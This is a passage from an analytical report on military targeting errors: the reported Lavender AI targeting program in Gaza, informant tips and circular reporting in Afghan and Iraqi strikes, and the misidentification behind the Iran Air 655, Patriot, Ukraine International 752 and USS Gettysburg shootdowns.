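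In a letter published by Senator Warren's office in July 2023, senators argued that the Pentagon might still have a "deadly confirmation bias" and be resisting outside information. The investigation at least partly supports their concern. As in Takhar, people who lived nearby knew who the dead man was and said so within days. The military took a year to agree publicly.

### Lavender in Gaza, 2023–2024

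In April 2024, two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI program called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza for attack. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the program had marked tens of thousands of people and that early in the war staff treated its output almost as if it were a human decision. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets.

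According to the officers, about 10 percent of the people Lavender marked were mistakes, a figure they said the army reached by checking a sample of several hundred. Some of those wrongly marked had the same name and nickname as a militant, and others used a phone that had once belonged to one. Police, civil defence workers and relatives of militants could also be marked because their communications resembled those of militants. Ordinary record matching has the same weaknesses, and a program that learns from communication patterns will have them too unless its developers correct for them.

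Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. Gaza had about 2.2 million residents, so a program that wrongly listed that many would still have been right about more than 99.8 percent of the people who were not militants.

The sample may also understate the error rate, because checkers could compare Lavender's results only with the army's other files, some of which could contain the same wrong name or phone number. The error rate would also change if the army lowered the threshold for marking someone, and the officers said the number of targets varied with that threshold.

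Human reviewers could in principle have caught many of these errors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeats the officers' claim that reviews were often a "rubber stamp" lasting as little as 20 seconds. The officers told Abraham that the reviewer mainly checked that the target was male. This adds about one point of match weight at most, and less if most people on the list were already men. Checking when the army last confirmed who was using the phone would have been more useful.

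The Israeli military disputed this account, denying that it used AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Nover notes that the military did not deny in its statement that Lavender existed. The two sides may partly be describing the same software, since a program that combines records about a person can be hard to distinguish from one that scores him. Their more fundamental disagreement is about what the analysts did with the results.

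The military has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI in their work in Gaza, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch reviewed the public evidence on the military's digital targeting tools, including Lavender, and warned that they appeared to rely on faulty data and rough estimates. The 10 percent figure and the 20-second reviews still rest on what the officers told Abraham. Records of how the army drew its sample and how long reviewers spent on each name would be the best evidence for checking both.

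## Tips from human sources with their own motives

Analysts can misread phone records, as they apparently did before the Takhar strike, but a human source may deliberately deceive them. A person who tells soldiers that his neighbour is a Taliban commander may want the neighbour's land or contract, or revenge, and a foreign army that acts on tips can do the killing for him. The tip may still be true, because people who hate a militant have a good reason to report him.

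### How the US Army grades a report

Under the US Army's manual on human intelligence, *FM 2-22.3* (2006), collectors grade each report with a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but logical and consistent with other information |
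| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, agrees with some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true: unconfirmed, possible but not logical |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable: not logical, and other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter depends on what the source has reported before. A source with no history gets an F, but under the manual this does not mean the source is distrusted. Grading rules posted by ETURWG, a working group on representing uncertainty, require graders to assign the letter and the number independently, so that a source's good reputation does not make a weak story look stronger.

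A source's letter grade for reliability is a poor guide to whether he is lying for personal reasons. An informant may report truthfully on roadside bombs for a year, earn a B, and then falsely identify the man who shot his brother as an insurgent. Neither the letter grade nor the number grade for the information's credibility separately records what the source stands to gain from a particular report.

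The number has a different weakness, which is that a report scores better when it agrees with what is already on file. A liar who knows whom the soldiers suspect can make his story fit and get a 2. Under the rules that ETURWG posted, a report that conflicts sharply with a target's established pattern of behaviour gets a 5, so a true report that a commander has changed sides could score worse than a well-informed lie. Only a 1 requires independent confirmation, and graders often can't tell whether they have it, because intelligence officers hide their sources' names to protect them.

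### One story counted three times

Circular reporting occurs when one story arrives through several channels and staff count it as several independent reports. Suppose a contractor wants to get rid of a competitor. He tells the district police chief and an interpreter that the man shelters militants, and has a cousin tell a Special Forces team. The chief and the interpreter each pass the claim to a different office. The three resulting reports differ in wording and date, so a grader who doesn't know they all came from the contractor could reasonably rate the claim as confirmed.

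Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a source's motive matters. Suppose a contractor accuses a competitor of sheltering militants, and the chance that this was true before the tip was 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. The contractor would make the accusation with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, because he would profit either way. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so the accusation doubles the odds to 2 to 19.

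| What staff count | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No tip | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One accusation | 2 to 19 | about 10% |
| Three retellings, treated as independent | 8 to 19 | about 30% |
| Ten retellings, treated as independent | 1,024 to 19 | about 98% |

The probability that a tip is true stays at about 10 percent no matter how many times it is repeated. Hearing it again adds evidence only if the person passing the tip on would have stopped a false one, for instance because the police chief sent someone to check.

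The contractor's motive weakens his report because it raises the chance that he would make a false accusation to 0.4. If that chance were only 0.04 for a source with nothing to gain, a single report from that source would multiply the odds by 20 and bring the probability that the accusation is true to about 51 percent. That report would be stronger evidence than the three retellings, even if staff wrongly counted each one as a separate report.

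### The feud around Shindand airbase

On the night of 21 August 2008, US and Afghan troops went to Azizabad, a village in western Afghanistan's Herat province, to capture or kill the Taliban commander Mullah Sadeq. The fight that followed killed dozens of civilians, and many Afghans came to believe that a business rival of the host had sent the Americans there. The fullest public account of the background is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Role and Oversight of Private Security Contractors in Afghanistan* (2010).

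ArmorGroup, a security company, guarded the US airbase at nearby Shindand with men supplied by two local warlords, whom it called Mr White and Mr Pink. In December 2007 Pink shot White dead in the bazaar. White's brother Reza Khan took over his side of the business, and in January 2008 ArmorGroup fired Pink's men, saying they had been sending him details of the base's security. Reza's business grew, and by that summer an ArmorGroup sister company clearing mines for the United Nations was paying him $12,350 a month for guards, cooks, cleaners and vehicles.

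Pink's side and Reza's side each had reason to want the other on an American target list, and US forces considered Pink first. In the spring, Reza told an ArmorGroup manager that Pink had joined the Taliban and taken up kidnapping. The manager recorded this and added that US forces had confirmed it. In May, US troops at the base next to the airfield identified Pink as a potential target. A Marine officer there recalled five or six reports against Pink but had seen nothing conclusive tying him to the Taliban, and thought he was a "low level thug". ISAF rejected Pink's nomination as a target for lack of human intelligence reporting.

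The committee does not trace where those five or six reports began. If Reza was behind several of them, the troops may have been hearing one enemy's accusation repeatedly, and ISAF had better reason to refuse than it could have known.

### The tip about Mullah Sadeq

The accusations against Reza came mostly through two Afghans whom an Army sergeant called Romeo and Juliet. In July or early August they told the sergeant that Reza meant to use his contract money to buy Sadeq a government post in Herat. On 21 August they reported that Sadeq and other Taliban would meet at Reza's house that night. They returned that afternoon, apparently with a third person (unnamed in the committee's published text) who described the meeting's logistics and security. That night they phoned to say that Sadeq had arrived.

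A Marine officer did look for support elsewhere. Another US officer told him by email that Reza was Sadeq's uncle and that Sadeq was asking Reza for help with some kind of deal, perhaps to reconcile with the government. The committee treats this as corroboration, but it supports a link between the two men much more strongly than it supports a war council that night. Sadeq could have been visiting family or seeking terms rather than planning attacks. The committee does not say where the emailing officer got his information, so it may not have been independent of Romeo and Juliet. All the reports about the meeting reached the sergeant through those two.

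Earlier, the sergeant had heard that Reza was giving money to Taliban commanders. He recalled that nobody could act on this "because it was single source information". The tip about Sadeq went from first report to approved raid within a day. The tip included a time, a place and a name already on the military's target list. Such details make a report more urgent but not more likely to be true.

The troops came under fire as they approached. During the long battle that followed, an AC-130 gunship fired on the village and a drone dropped a 500-pound bomb. Reza died, along with seven guards who worked for ArmorGroup or its sister company. Searchers found cash, machine guns, anti-tank mines and thousands of rounds of ammunition.

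The gunfire was poor evidence for the tip, although it must have looked like proof at the time. Reza ran an armed guard force, and the man who had killed his brother was still at large, so his guards might well have shot at armed men approaching in the dark no matter who was staying in the house. The rifles are equally poor evidence, because his guards were armed. The mines are harder to explain as guards' equipment, although Afghan officials had already seized weapons from Reza that summer, in a dispute that some people at the companies attributed to unpaid bribes.

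### Four counts of the dead

The US military first reported 30 militants dead and no civilians, according to HeraldNet's *Feud, falsehoods inspired U.S. Afghan attack*. U.S. Central Command's *Coalition* (2008) announced on 2 September that the military's first inquiry had concluded that enemy fire justified the response. By then, Afghan and UN officials were reporting far higher death tolls.

| Who counted | Civilians killed | Other details |
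|---|---|---|
| First US inquiry | 5 to 7 | 30 to 35 Taliban also dead |
| Second US inquiry | 33 | 22 militants also dead |
| United Nations | about 90 | One UN official said its investigation was not exhaustive |
| Afghan Independent Human Rights Commission | 91 | 59 children, 19 women, 13 men |

Lincoln Daily News (2008) reported the UN official's caveat. The Afghan government's figure was also about 90. According to CBS News, the commission found that 76 of the dead belonged to Reza's extended family.

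RFE/RL reported that the US military reopened the case after mobile phone video of the bodies emerged. Brigadier General Michael Callan led the second inquiry. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. acknowledges higher Afghan civilian toll in strike* gives his breakdown of the 33: eight men, three women, 12 children and ten people he could not identify. He took these figures from the videos, so they leave out any bodies that were not filmed.

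Disputes over which men were fighters explain little of the gap. The commission counted 78 women and children, while Callan's total allows for at most 25, and only if all ten unidentified people were women or children. Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan* (2009) suggests two reasons for the difference: Callan dismissed villagers' testimony about the numbers, and he rejected consistent claims that some graves held more than one body. Without exhumations, neither side could prove its figure. But 33 is best read as a minimum, and the first inquiry's figure was plainly wrong.

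### Was the tip false?

President Karzai's spokesman said a rival tribe had fed the coalition "total misinformation" and that the operation had not killed a single Taliban, according to the Associated Press' *Afghanistan blames vetting for civilian deaths* (2008). Afghan police arrested three suspects as well as Pink, whom a court in Herat sentenced to death in February 2009 for supplying the false information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later told the Senate committee that the verdict had been overruled.

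Later that year, the film-maker Tom Roberts investigated the raid. HeraldNet reports that, in his account, the suspects were guards at the Shindand base, and provincial officials believed US forces had taken sides in a feud between villages over jobs there.

In his summary, Callan called the feud explanation "disingenuous, without merit" and said his evidence disproved it. He considered the intelligence credible. The Pentagon did not declassify his full report, so outsiders can't weigh that evidence. According to Human Rights Watch, his summary also dismissed villagers' testimony as financially or politically motivated. Motive is a fair reason to doubt testimony, but he should then have explained publicly why the informants had none.

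The case against Pink, like the case against Reza, may rest on circular reporting. A manager at the mine-clearing company wrote four days after the raid that "it is believed" the informant was one of Pink's men. Another of Reza's brothers, who took over the family business within a week, also blamed Pink, and the provincial officials may have heard the claim from the same family. Nobody has published evidence that Romeo or Juliet worked for Pink.

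US officials claimed to have killed Sadeq. Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan* (2010) describes leaked military records that mention a Taliban commander of that name in the region in October, November and December 2008. The commander may have been a different man with the same name, or Sadeq may have escaped. If Sadeq was never in the house, the most important part of the tip was wrong, whether or not anyone lied.

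The tip may have been partly true. According to the Los Angeles Times, Callan found that the intelligence described militants gathering for a commemoration, and some event evidently brought many people to Reza's compound that night. Because relatives bring their children to commemorations, even staff who believed the report had reason to expect families there.

They could also have learned more about the house from ArmorGroup, which worked on the airfield and knew that Reza supplied its guards. The Army's senior intelligence officer at the base next to the airfield told the committee he had not known this. Asking Reza's employers about him might have leaked the operation, a real worry because the troops had seen signs of leaks that summer. But an officer could have read the company's guard lists without mentioning a raid. The lists would have shown that the house belonged to an armed American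 subcontractor with a murderous competitor, which is a strong reason to ask who Romeo and Juliet's friends were. They would not have shown that the tip was false, since a guard can also help the Taliban.

### The convoy of elders and Khas Uruzgan

On 20 December 2001, US aircraft attacked a convoy in eastern Afghanistan that was carrying tribal elders to Hamid Karzai's inauguration in Kabul two days later. Estimates of the dead ran from about 50 to 65. Survivors and local leaders accused Pacha Khan Zadran, a commander who wanted to control the region, of telling the Americans that the passengers were Taliban or al-Qaeda. The Pentagon insisted that the convoy was a legitimate target and that people in it had fired at the aircraft. No published inquiry has established who supplied the information. Karzai's staff could have told the Americans which delegations they were expecting.

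In January 2002, US Special Forces raided a school and a government compound in Khas Uruzgan, a district north of Kandahar. They killed at least 16 people and captured 27, whom they released two weeks later. The dead had been working for the new government and collecting weapons from former Taliban. Local people blamed a struggle for power in the district. In February, defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld conceded that the dead were neither Taliban nor al-Qaeda, but he would not call the raid a mistake, saying they had fired first.

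A false accusation is most convincing when it misdescribes something real. The government's men were guarding a store of weapons, which from a distance would have looked the same as a Taliban depot. Surveillance would have confirmed what the informant said he had seen without revealing that he had lied about who owned the weapons. A call to Karzai's officials might have exposed the lie, although they too could have favoured one side in a local quarrel.

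### Dora Farms

A source can also be wrong without any known reason to lie. On 20 March 2003 the invasion of Iraq began with an attempt to kill Saddam Hussein at Dora Farms, an estate on the edge of Baghdad. Iraqi agents working for the CIA had reported that he was spending the night there, possibly in a bunker. President Bush had a few hours to decide. Two F-117 aircraft dropped bunker-piercing bombs, and dozens of cruise missiles followed. According to reports at the time, one civilian was killed and 14 were wounded.

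Saddam appeared on television within hours. Americans who searched the site after the invasion found no bunker, and US researchers who studied captured records and questioned his former aides concluded that he had not been to the farm since 1995. Nobody has shown that the agents invented the story. They may have seen guards or family members arrive and reasonably inferred that he was there. According to published accounts, the agents' reports all reached Washington through one CIA team, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the number of agents suggested.

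In the Saddam case, it is hard to name a check that staff could have made in the time they had. Saddam hid his movements from most of his own government, so staff had no official to telephone and no guest list to consult. At Azizabad, in the convoy case and at Khas Uruzgan, someone within easy reach already knew who the intended targets were and who might wish them harm. Staff can detect a false tip when they can check a fact of that kind before they have to act, and the answer would be different if the tip were false. The informant's sincerity matters less, because staff can seldom measure it.

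### The case for acting on one source

Commanders have a serious argument for sometimes relying on a single report. Few people know where a militant leader will sleep, and a second witness may never appear. People can also die while commanders wait. US forces believed Sadeq was coordinating bomb attacks in two provinces, and a chance to catch him might last one night. The strike on Dora Farms might have made the war much shorter, which could justify it even if it was likely to fail.

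Weighing the possible gain from a strike against civilian lives works only if commanders have a realistic idea of the odds of success. None of the 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion killed its target. If each had had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of 50 failures in a row would have been about 1 in 200. The odds were probably worse than one in ten, so commanders were probably overestimating them when they weighed the possible gain against civilian lives.

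The argument is also stronger for some kinds of action than others. One source can justify watching a house for another night, or stopping a convoy at a checkpoint and asking the passengers who they are, but it is a much weaker basis for dropping a bomb. A ground raid falls in between, since soldiers can in principle see whom they have found. At Azizabad, however, the shooting began before the soldiers could see who was there, and the aircraft were responding to the gunfire.

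Grading should improve the odds over time as bad informants' grades fall, but only if the office that keeps the grades learns when a report was false. Callan concluded that the intelligence for Azizabad was credible. *US Issues New Findings on Controversial Afghan Strike*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes his summary, which calls claims that rule-breaking killed up to 90 civilians "unsubstantiated". If the graders accepted his conclusion, the raid would have counted in Romeo and Juliet's favour.

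## Misread radar and identification data: Iran Air 655 and later shootdowns

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. When the captain fired, the ship's computers had the airliner's correct height, speed and identification code, but his officers were telling him that a fighter was diving towards the ship.

The best evidence is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had tapes from the ship's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and missiles. The tapes recorded every track (the radar record of one moving object) and many of the operators' actions.

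The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, ran its own inquiry and found that the airliner's crew were properly qualified (*Excerpts From Report of ICAO Fact-Finding Investigation*, 1989). In a memorial to the International Court of Justice, Iran (1990) objected that ICAO had taken much of its account from Fogarty's report and could not corroborate most of it. The objection is fair, but the tapes contradict the Vincennes crew's story and the Pentagon's first statements, so it is hard to see why an American would have falsified them that way. The crew of another US ship, the frigate Sides, also remembered the aircraft climbing.

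### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

The Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when the airliner, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. It left at 10:17 Iranian time (06:47 UTC), 27 minutes late. Iran's air force used the same airport and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The table shows what the Vincennes's systems recorded, with distances in nautical miles (1.85 km).

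| Time (UTC) | Distance | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Events on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | | | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | The identification supervisor has checked the airline timetable |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | The supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
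| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | about 350 | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | Late in this minute, the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | The first missile leaves |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | The missile hits |

The airliner climbed the whole way, inside an air corridor 20 nautical miles wide. But the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots, or about 512 miles per hour. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. He was evidently relying on the ship's report. The tapes show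 that the airliner was flying at about 441 miles per hour.

The crew could have identified the flight from the airline timetable. According to Iran's memorial, a copy on board the ship listed Flight 655 as crossing the Gulf between 06:20 and 07:15 UTC, so the aircraft was within its scheduled window when the missiles hit it. The supervisor checked the timetable when the track first appeared but did not make the match. Anyone looking only for a 10:17 departure would have found none.

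The Vincennes sent eight warnings on two distress frequencies, one military and one civil. The warnings addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14" and gave its course and speed. An airline pilot who heard them could not easily have known they were meant for him, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civil distress frequency. Fogarty recommended that warnings include the aircraft's transponder code, a number the crew set themselves. The Vincennes had the code since the first minute but never used it in a warning. The Sides included it in a single warning on the civil frequency, less than two minutes before the missile hit.

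### Transponder codes and a signal from the airport

A radar echo gives an object's position and movement but does not identify it. To identify an aircraft, a ship transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft sends a coded reply. Armed forces call this identification friend or foe (IFF), and the replies come in several modes.

| Mode | Who uses it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
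| I and II | Military aircraft | A code for the aircraft or its mission |
| III | Civil and military aircraft | A four-digit code set by the crew |
| C | Civil and military aircraft | Height |
| IV | Military aircraft | An encrypted reply |

US intelligence associated Mode II code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. Iran Air 655 sent Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with a Mode II transponder.

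The Aegis system automatically questioned aircraft and attached each reply to a track. It recorded only Mode III for the airliner. The identification supervisor could also question aircraft with a separate device, whose replies did not always go into the track record. This device accepted replies only from a set distance, which the operator had to change by hand as the target moved. Fogarty's analysts found that the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. At its recorded speeds, the airliner flew six or seven nautical miles in that time, while the device was still taking replies from the airport.

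A military aircraft parked there could therefore have replied to the identification signal meant for the airliner. A ship so far away would not normally have received the reply, but that morning layers of air near the sea were carrying radio waves beyond the horizon, an effect called ducting. When the supervisor saw Mode II code 1100, he matched the reply to the wrong aircraft and announced a possible F-14.

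The tapes show that the system never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner and that the supervisor's device had the wrong distance setting. It is an inference that the signal came from a parked aircraft. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, called this plausible but said nobody could verify the signal's source.

In its memorial, Iran rejects the whole explanation and argues that the US warships did not misidentify the flight. But the Vincennes reported an inbound F-14 to its commander several minutes before it fired, when nobody on the ship yet needed an excuse for a shootdown. An officer on the Sides remembered hearing the report.

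Crowe did not think the misattributed reply was critical, because military aircraft can also send Mode III codes, or no code at all, and the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft coming towards him. He was right that 6760 did not prove the aircraft was an airliner. But once an operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large display, the ship began addressing its warnings to a fighter, and the regional commander, who could not check the data himself, relied on the label when he agreed to the engagement.

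### A descent that the radar did not record

Crowe found the mistake about the aircraft's altitude by far the most puzzling. Captain Will Rogers received correct altitude figures until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who tracked contacts, reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, eventually shouting. The air-warfare officer passed the reports on to Rogers without looking at his own console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

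Fogarty suggested, among other explanations, that the coordinator read out distances that others took for altitudes, or that he confused the two numbers himself. The figures fit this well. When the airliner was 12 miles away, it was at 12,370 feet, so its distance in miles was almost the same number as its altitude in thousands of feet. As it flew closer, the distance fell while the altitude rose. According to Crist, the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate someone would get by mistaking miles for thousands of feet. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

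The swap does not explain why several others remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. In one man's case, Fogarty found that the airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea. The man had apparently seen a correct reading but misremembered it as coming before the missile hit.

The captain mainly used four large screens, each 42 inches across, which could not show height. An operator could read an aircraft's height on a smaller console, but he had to remember the previous figure to tell whether it was climbing. The large screens also drew the air corridor as a single line, which may have encouraged Rogers's view that an airliner three or four miles off the centre was suspicious. After he and defense secretary Frank Carlucci visited a mock-up of the system, Crowe recommended adding height and the words "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens.

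Three other people on watch supported the coordinator's account, but Crowe doubted that they had reached it independently. They could all hear the same circuit, so all four accounts could have come from one man's error.

### Track number 4474

The track numbers may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but within minutes the number changed to 4131. Later analysts say the Sides had given the same aircraft the number 4131, and the ships' computers recognised the duplicate and kept only that number. Track number 4474 then went to another aircraft. At 06:52, a fire-control operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds, and his console showed a contact 110 miles to the southeast, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

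Those analysts inferred that someone on the Vincennes had asked about the airliner by its old track number and received data on the other aircraft, which they describe as an American jet descending to land. This would explain well why crew members remembered a speed of 445 to 450 knots when the airliner's recorded speed never passed 385.

The reused track number fits the timing less well. Track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, probably before the coordinator's most urgent reports of a descent. The reused number could more easily explain why some operators remembered the aircraft descending when it was about 20 miles away, around the time track 4474 was on the operator's console.

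Fogarty concluded that no track mix-up had occurred on the data link between the ships, because no two aircraft had shared track number 4131. But his finding does not cover 4474, the suspicious number. The tapes cannot show whether a mix-up involved 4474, because they did not record what the captain and his two senior officers selected on their displays.

In 2001, the researchers Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma analysed the incident as a failure of data quality. *A Contextual Data Quality Analysis for Credit Risk Management in Financial Institutions* cites their conclusion that data quality was among the causes. This is convincing if quality means more than accuracy, because the computer had the right height but the people making the decision could not easily see it. One aircraft also had two numbers, one number referred to two aircraft, and a transponder reply reached the supervisor without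 a reliable link to its sender.

### Expectation, the gun battle and the captain

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's memories differed from the tapes. They suggested that once the coordinator believed he was tracking an F-14, he may have unconsciously distorted new data to fit that belief, a form of confirmation bias they called "scenario fulfillment". The crew had reason to expect an attack because intelligence had warned of Iranian action around the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate Stark the year before, killing 37 sailors.

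General alertness cannot fully explain the error, because the crew of the Sides, about 18 miles away, had received the same warnings. Two of its operators judged the aircraft to be a civilian flight carrying pilgrims, although the officer in charge of the ship's weapons did not recall hearing this. The captain of the Sides did not consider the aircraft a threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship and was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. His ship was also not fighting gunboats.

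On the Vincennes, one of the two main guns jammed at 06:50, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks. Rogers kept his display on the gunboats, and he decided to fire only about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible air threat.

The way Rogers had organised the watch also left no effective second check on the reports. He had placed his best air-warfare officer beside him, but that officer also handled radio reports to headquarters. The officer who would normally have coordinated the air picture had not finished qualifying for the post and acted largely as another console operator. The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* describes a 1992 thesis that also looked at organisational and contextual factors, not only stress.

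Other analysts blame the captain's aggressiveness, according to Wikiwand's *Iran Air Flight 655*. Iran argued that he had brought his ship into Iranian territorial waters, and Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been there. If Rogers had not pursued the gunboats, he would have had more time and less reason to link the aircraft to an attack. But he also showed some restraint. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but waited because it was emitting no fighter radar signals.

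Rogers also had a chance to reconsider when, at about 06:51, one of his officers saw the aircraft rising slowly, jumped up and told him it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment, but nobody resolved the doubt.

The American reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought this unlikely, because the aircraft was still unidentified, approaching and not answering. Crist's view seems somewhat stronger, since Rogers had already held fire when the supposed F-14 was 20 miles away. But the aircraft was much closer by the time he fired, and he could not have waited much longer if it had been a fighter.

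Fogarty recommended no punishment. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare officer, but Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies the officer as Commander Lustig and reports that investigators faulted him for not adequately verifying what he told the captain.

Iran's memorial lists 274 passengers, 65 of them children or infants, and 16 crew among the dead. In March 1989 the ICAO Council attributed the accidental destruction of the airliner to "events and errors in identification", according to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). Iran had wanted the Council to condemn the United States and recognise an international crime. Iran and the United States settled Iran's lawsuit in February 1996, according to the International Court of Justice's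 *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (2000), and the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot missile killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, in his F/A-18. The Vincennes crew had misread correct data, but in these cases the Patriot's computer wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and White's jet as a ballistic missile.

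A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, far more broadly than the threat from Iraq required. An aircraft descending towards its base could match them. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked the codes for one of the modes that might have identified the aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

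The battery's computer therefore had the Tornado's movements right but lacked its identity. Other parts of the coalition knew the aircraft was on its way home, but the battery had limited access to the wider air picture because its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. In White's case, too, other coalition units knew a friendly jet was there, but the Patriot crew fired because its data showed an incoming missile.

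A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also found that IFF had performed poorly and that air-defence systems did not combine their information. The Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for each missile. With so many friendly flights, even a low rate of misclassification could lead to a shootdown.

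The day after the Tornado's loss, a US F-16 pilot fired at what he thought was an enemy radar that had locked on to him. It was a Patriot radar, and nobody was hurt.

### Ukraine International Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran's main airport, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked US forces in Iraq with ballistic missiles a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace. Iran admitted the shootdown three days later.

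Iran's final report on the shootdown of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, published in March 2021, blames a chain of errors. The air defence unit had moved shortly before the attack, and its crew had not realigned the radar with north, so the radar's bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was flying away from the airport, but it appeared to the operator to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. He tried to contact his command centre, the message did not get through, and he fired without permission.

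A radar with this fault would show each target at the right distance but in the wrong direction, so an aircraft 10 km away would appear more than 15 km from its true position. The fault would not affect readings of height, speed or rate of climb. On Iran's account, the unit had correct data showing a climbing aircraft flying at an airliner's speed, but a false direction for it. Civil air traffic controllers and the military officers who coordinated with them had the flight's correct position and identity.

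The fault should also have affected everything else on the screen. Other airliners had left the same airport that morning, and their tracks would have appeared to start where there was no runway. An operator could have compared one of those tracks with a known flight path, but only if he suspected the radar and had time to check before firing.

Canada, which lost 55 citizens, rejected Iran's report as incomplete and unsupported by hard evidence. Its own forensic team concluded in June 2021 that Iran's civil and military authorities had been reckless, but found no evidence of a premeditated attack. The team criticized the operator, as well as the commanders who had put him there and the officials who had let airliners keep flying. Its findings are compatible with a misaligned radar, but suggest that the misalignment is not a sufficient explanation.

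Outsiders have little physical evidence to test Iran's account. Workers reportedly used bulldozers to collect parts of the aircraft before foreign experts could examine them in place. The unit's radar recordings, if they survive, would show the size of the alignment error and whether earlier flights also appeared in the wrong direction. In 2023 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued Iran at the International Court of Justice under the 1971 Montreal Convention on crimes against civil aviation, one of the treaties Iran had invoked against the United States over Flight 655.

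### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at a second but missed. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the Gettysburg was protecting. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. Both people in the first jet ejected and survived.

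The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him at the time. He had lost track of the situation around his ship, and the staff in the combat information centre did not help him recover. He therefore had access to enough correct information to prevent the shot, as Rogers had. The report also describes problems with the systems that should have identified friendly aircraft and shared their positions between ships, so his display may not have shown all of this information.

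The carrier had launched the jets and was expecting them back, so the Gettysburg could have checked with it while there was still time. Investigators faulted the strike group for too little joint training and the cruiser's crew for not challenging their captain forcefully enough.

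## Misread drone video: the Kabul strike of August 2021

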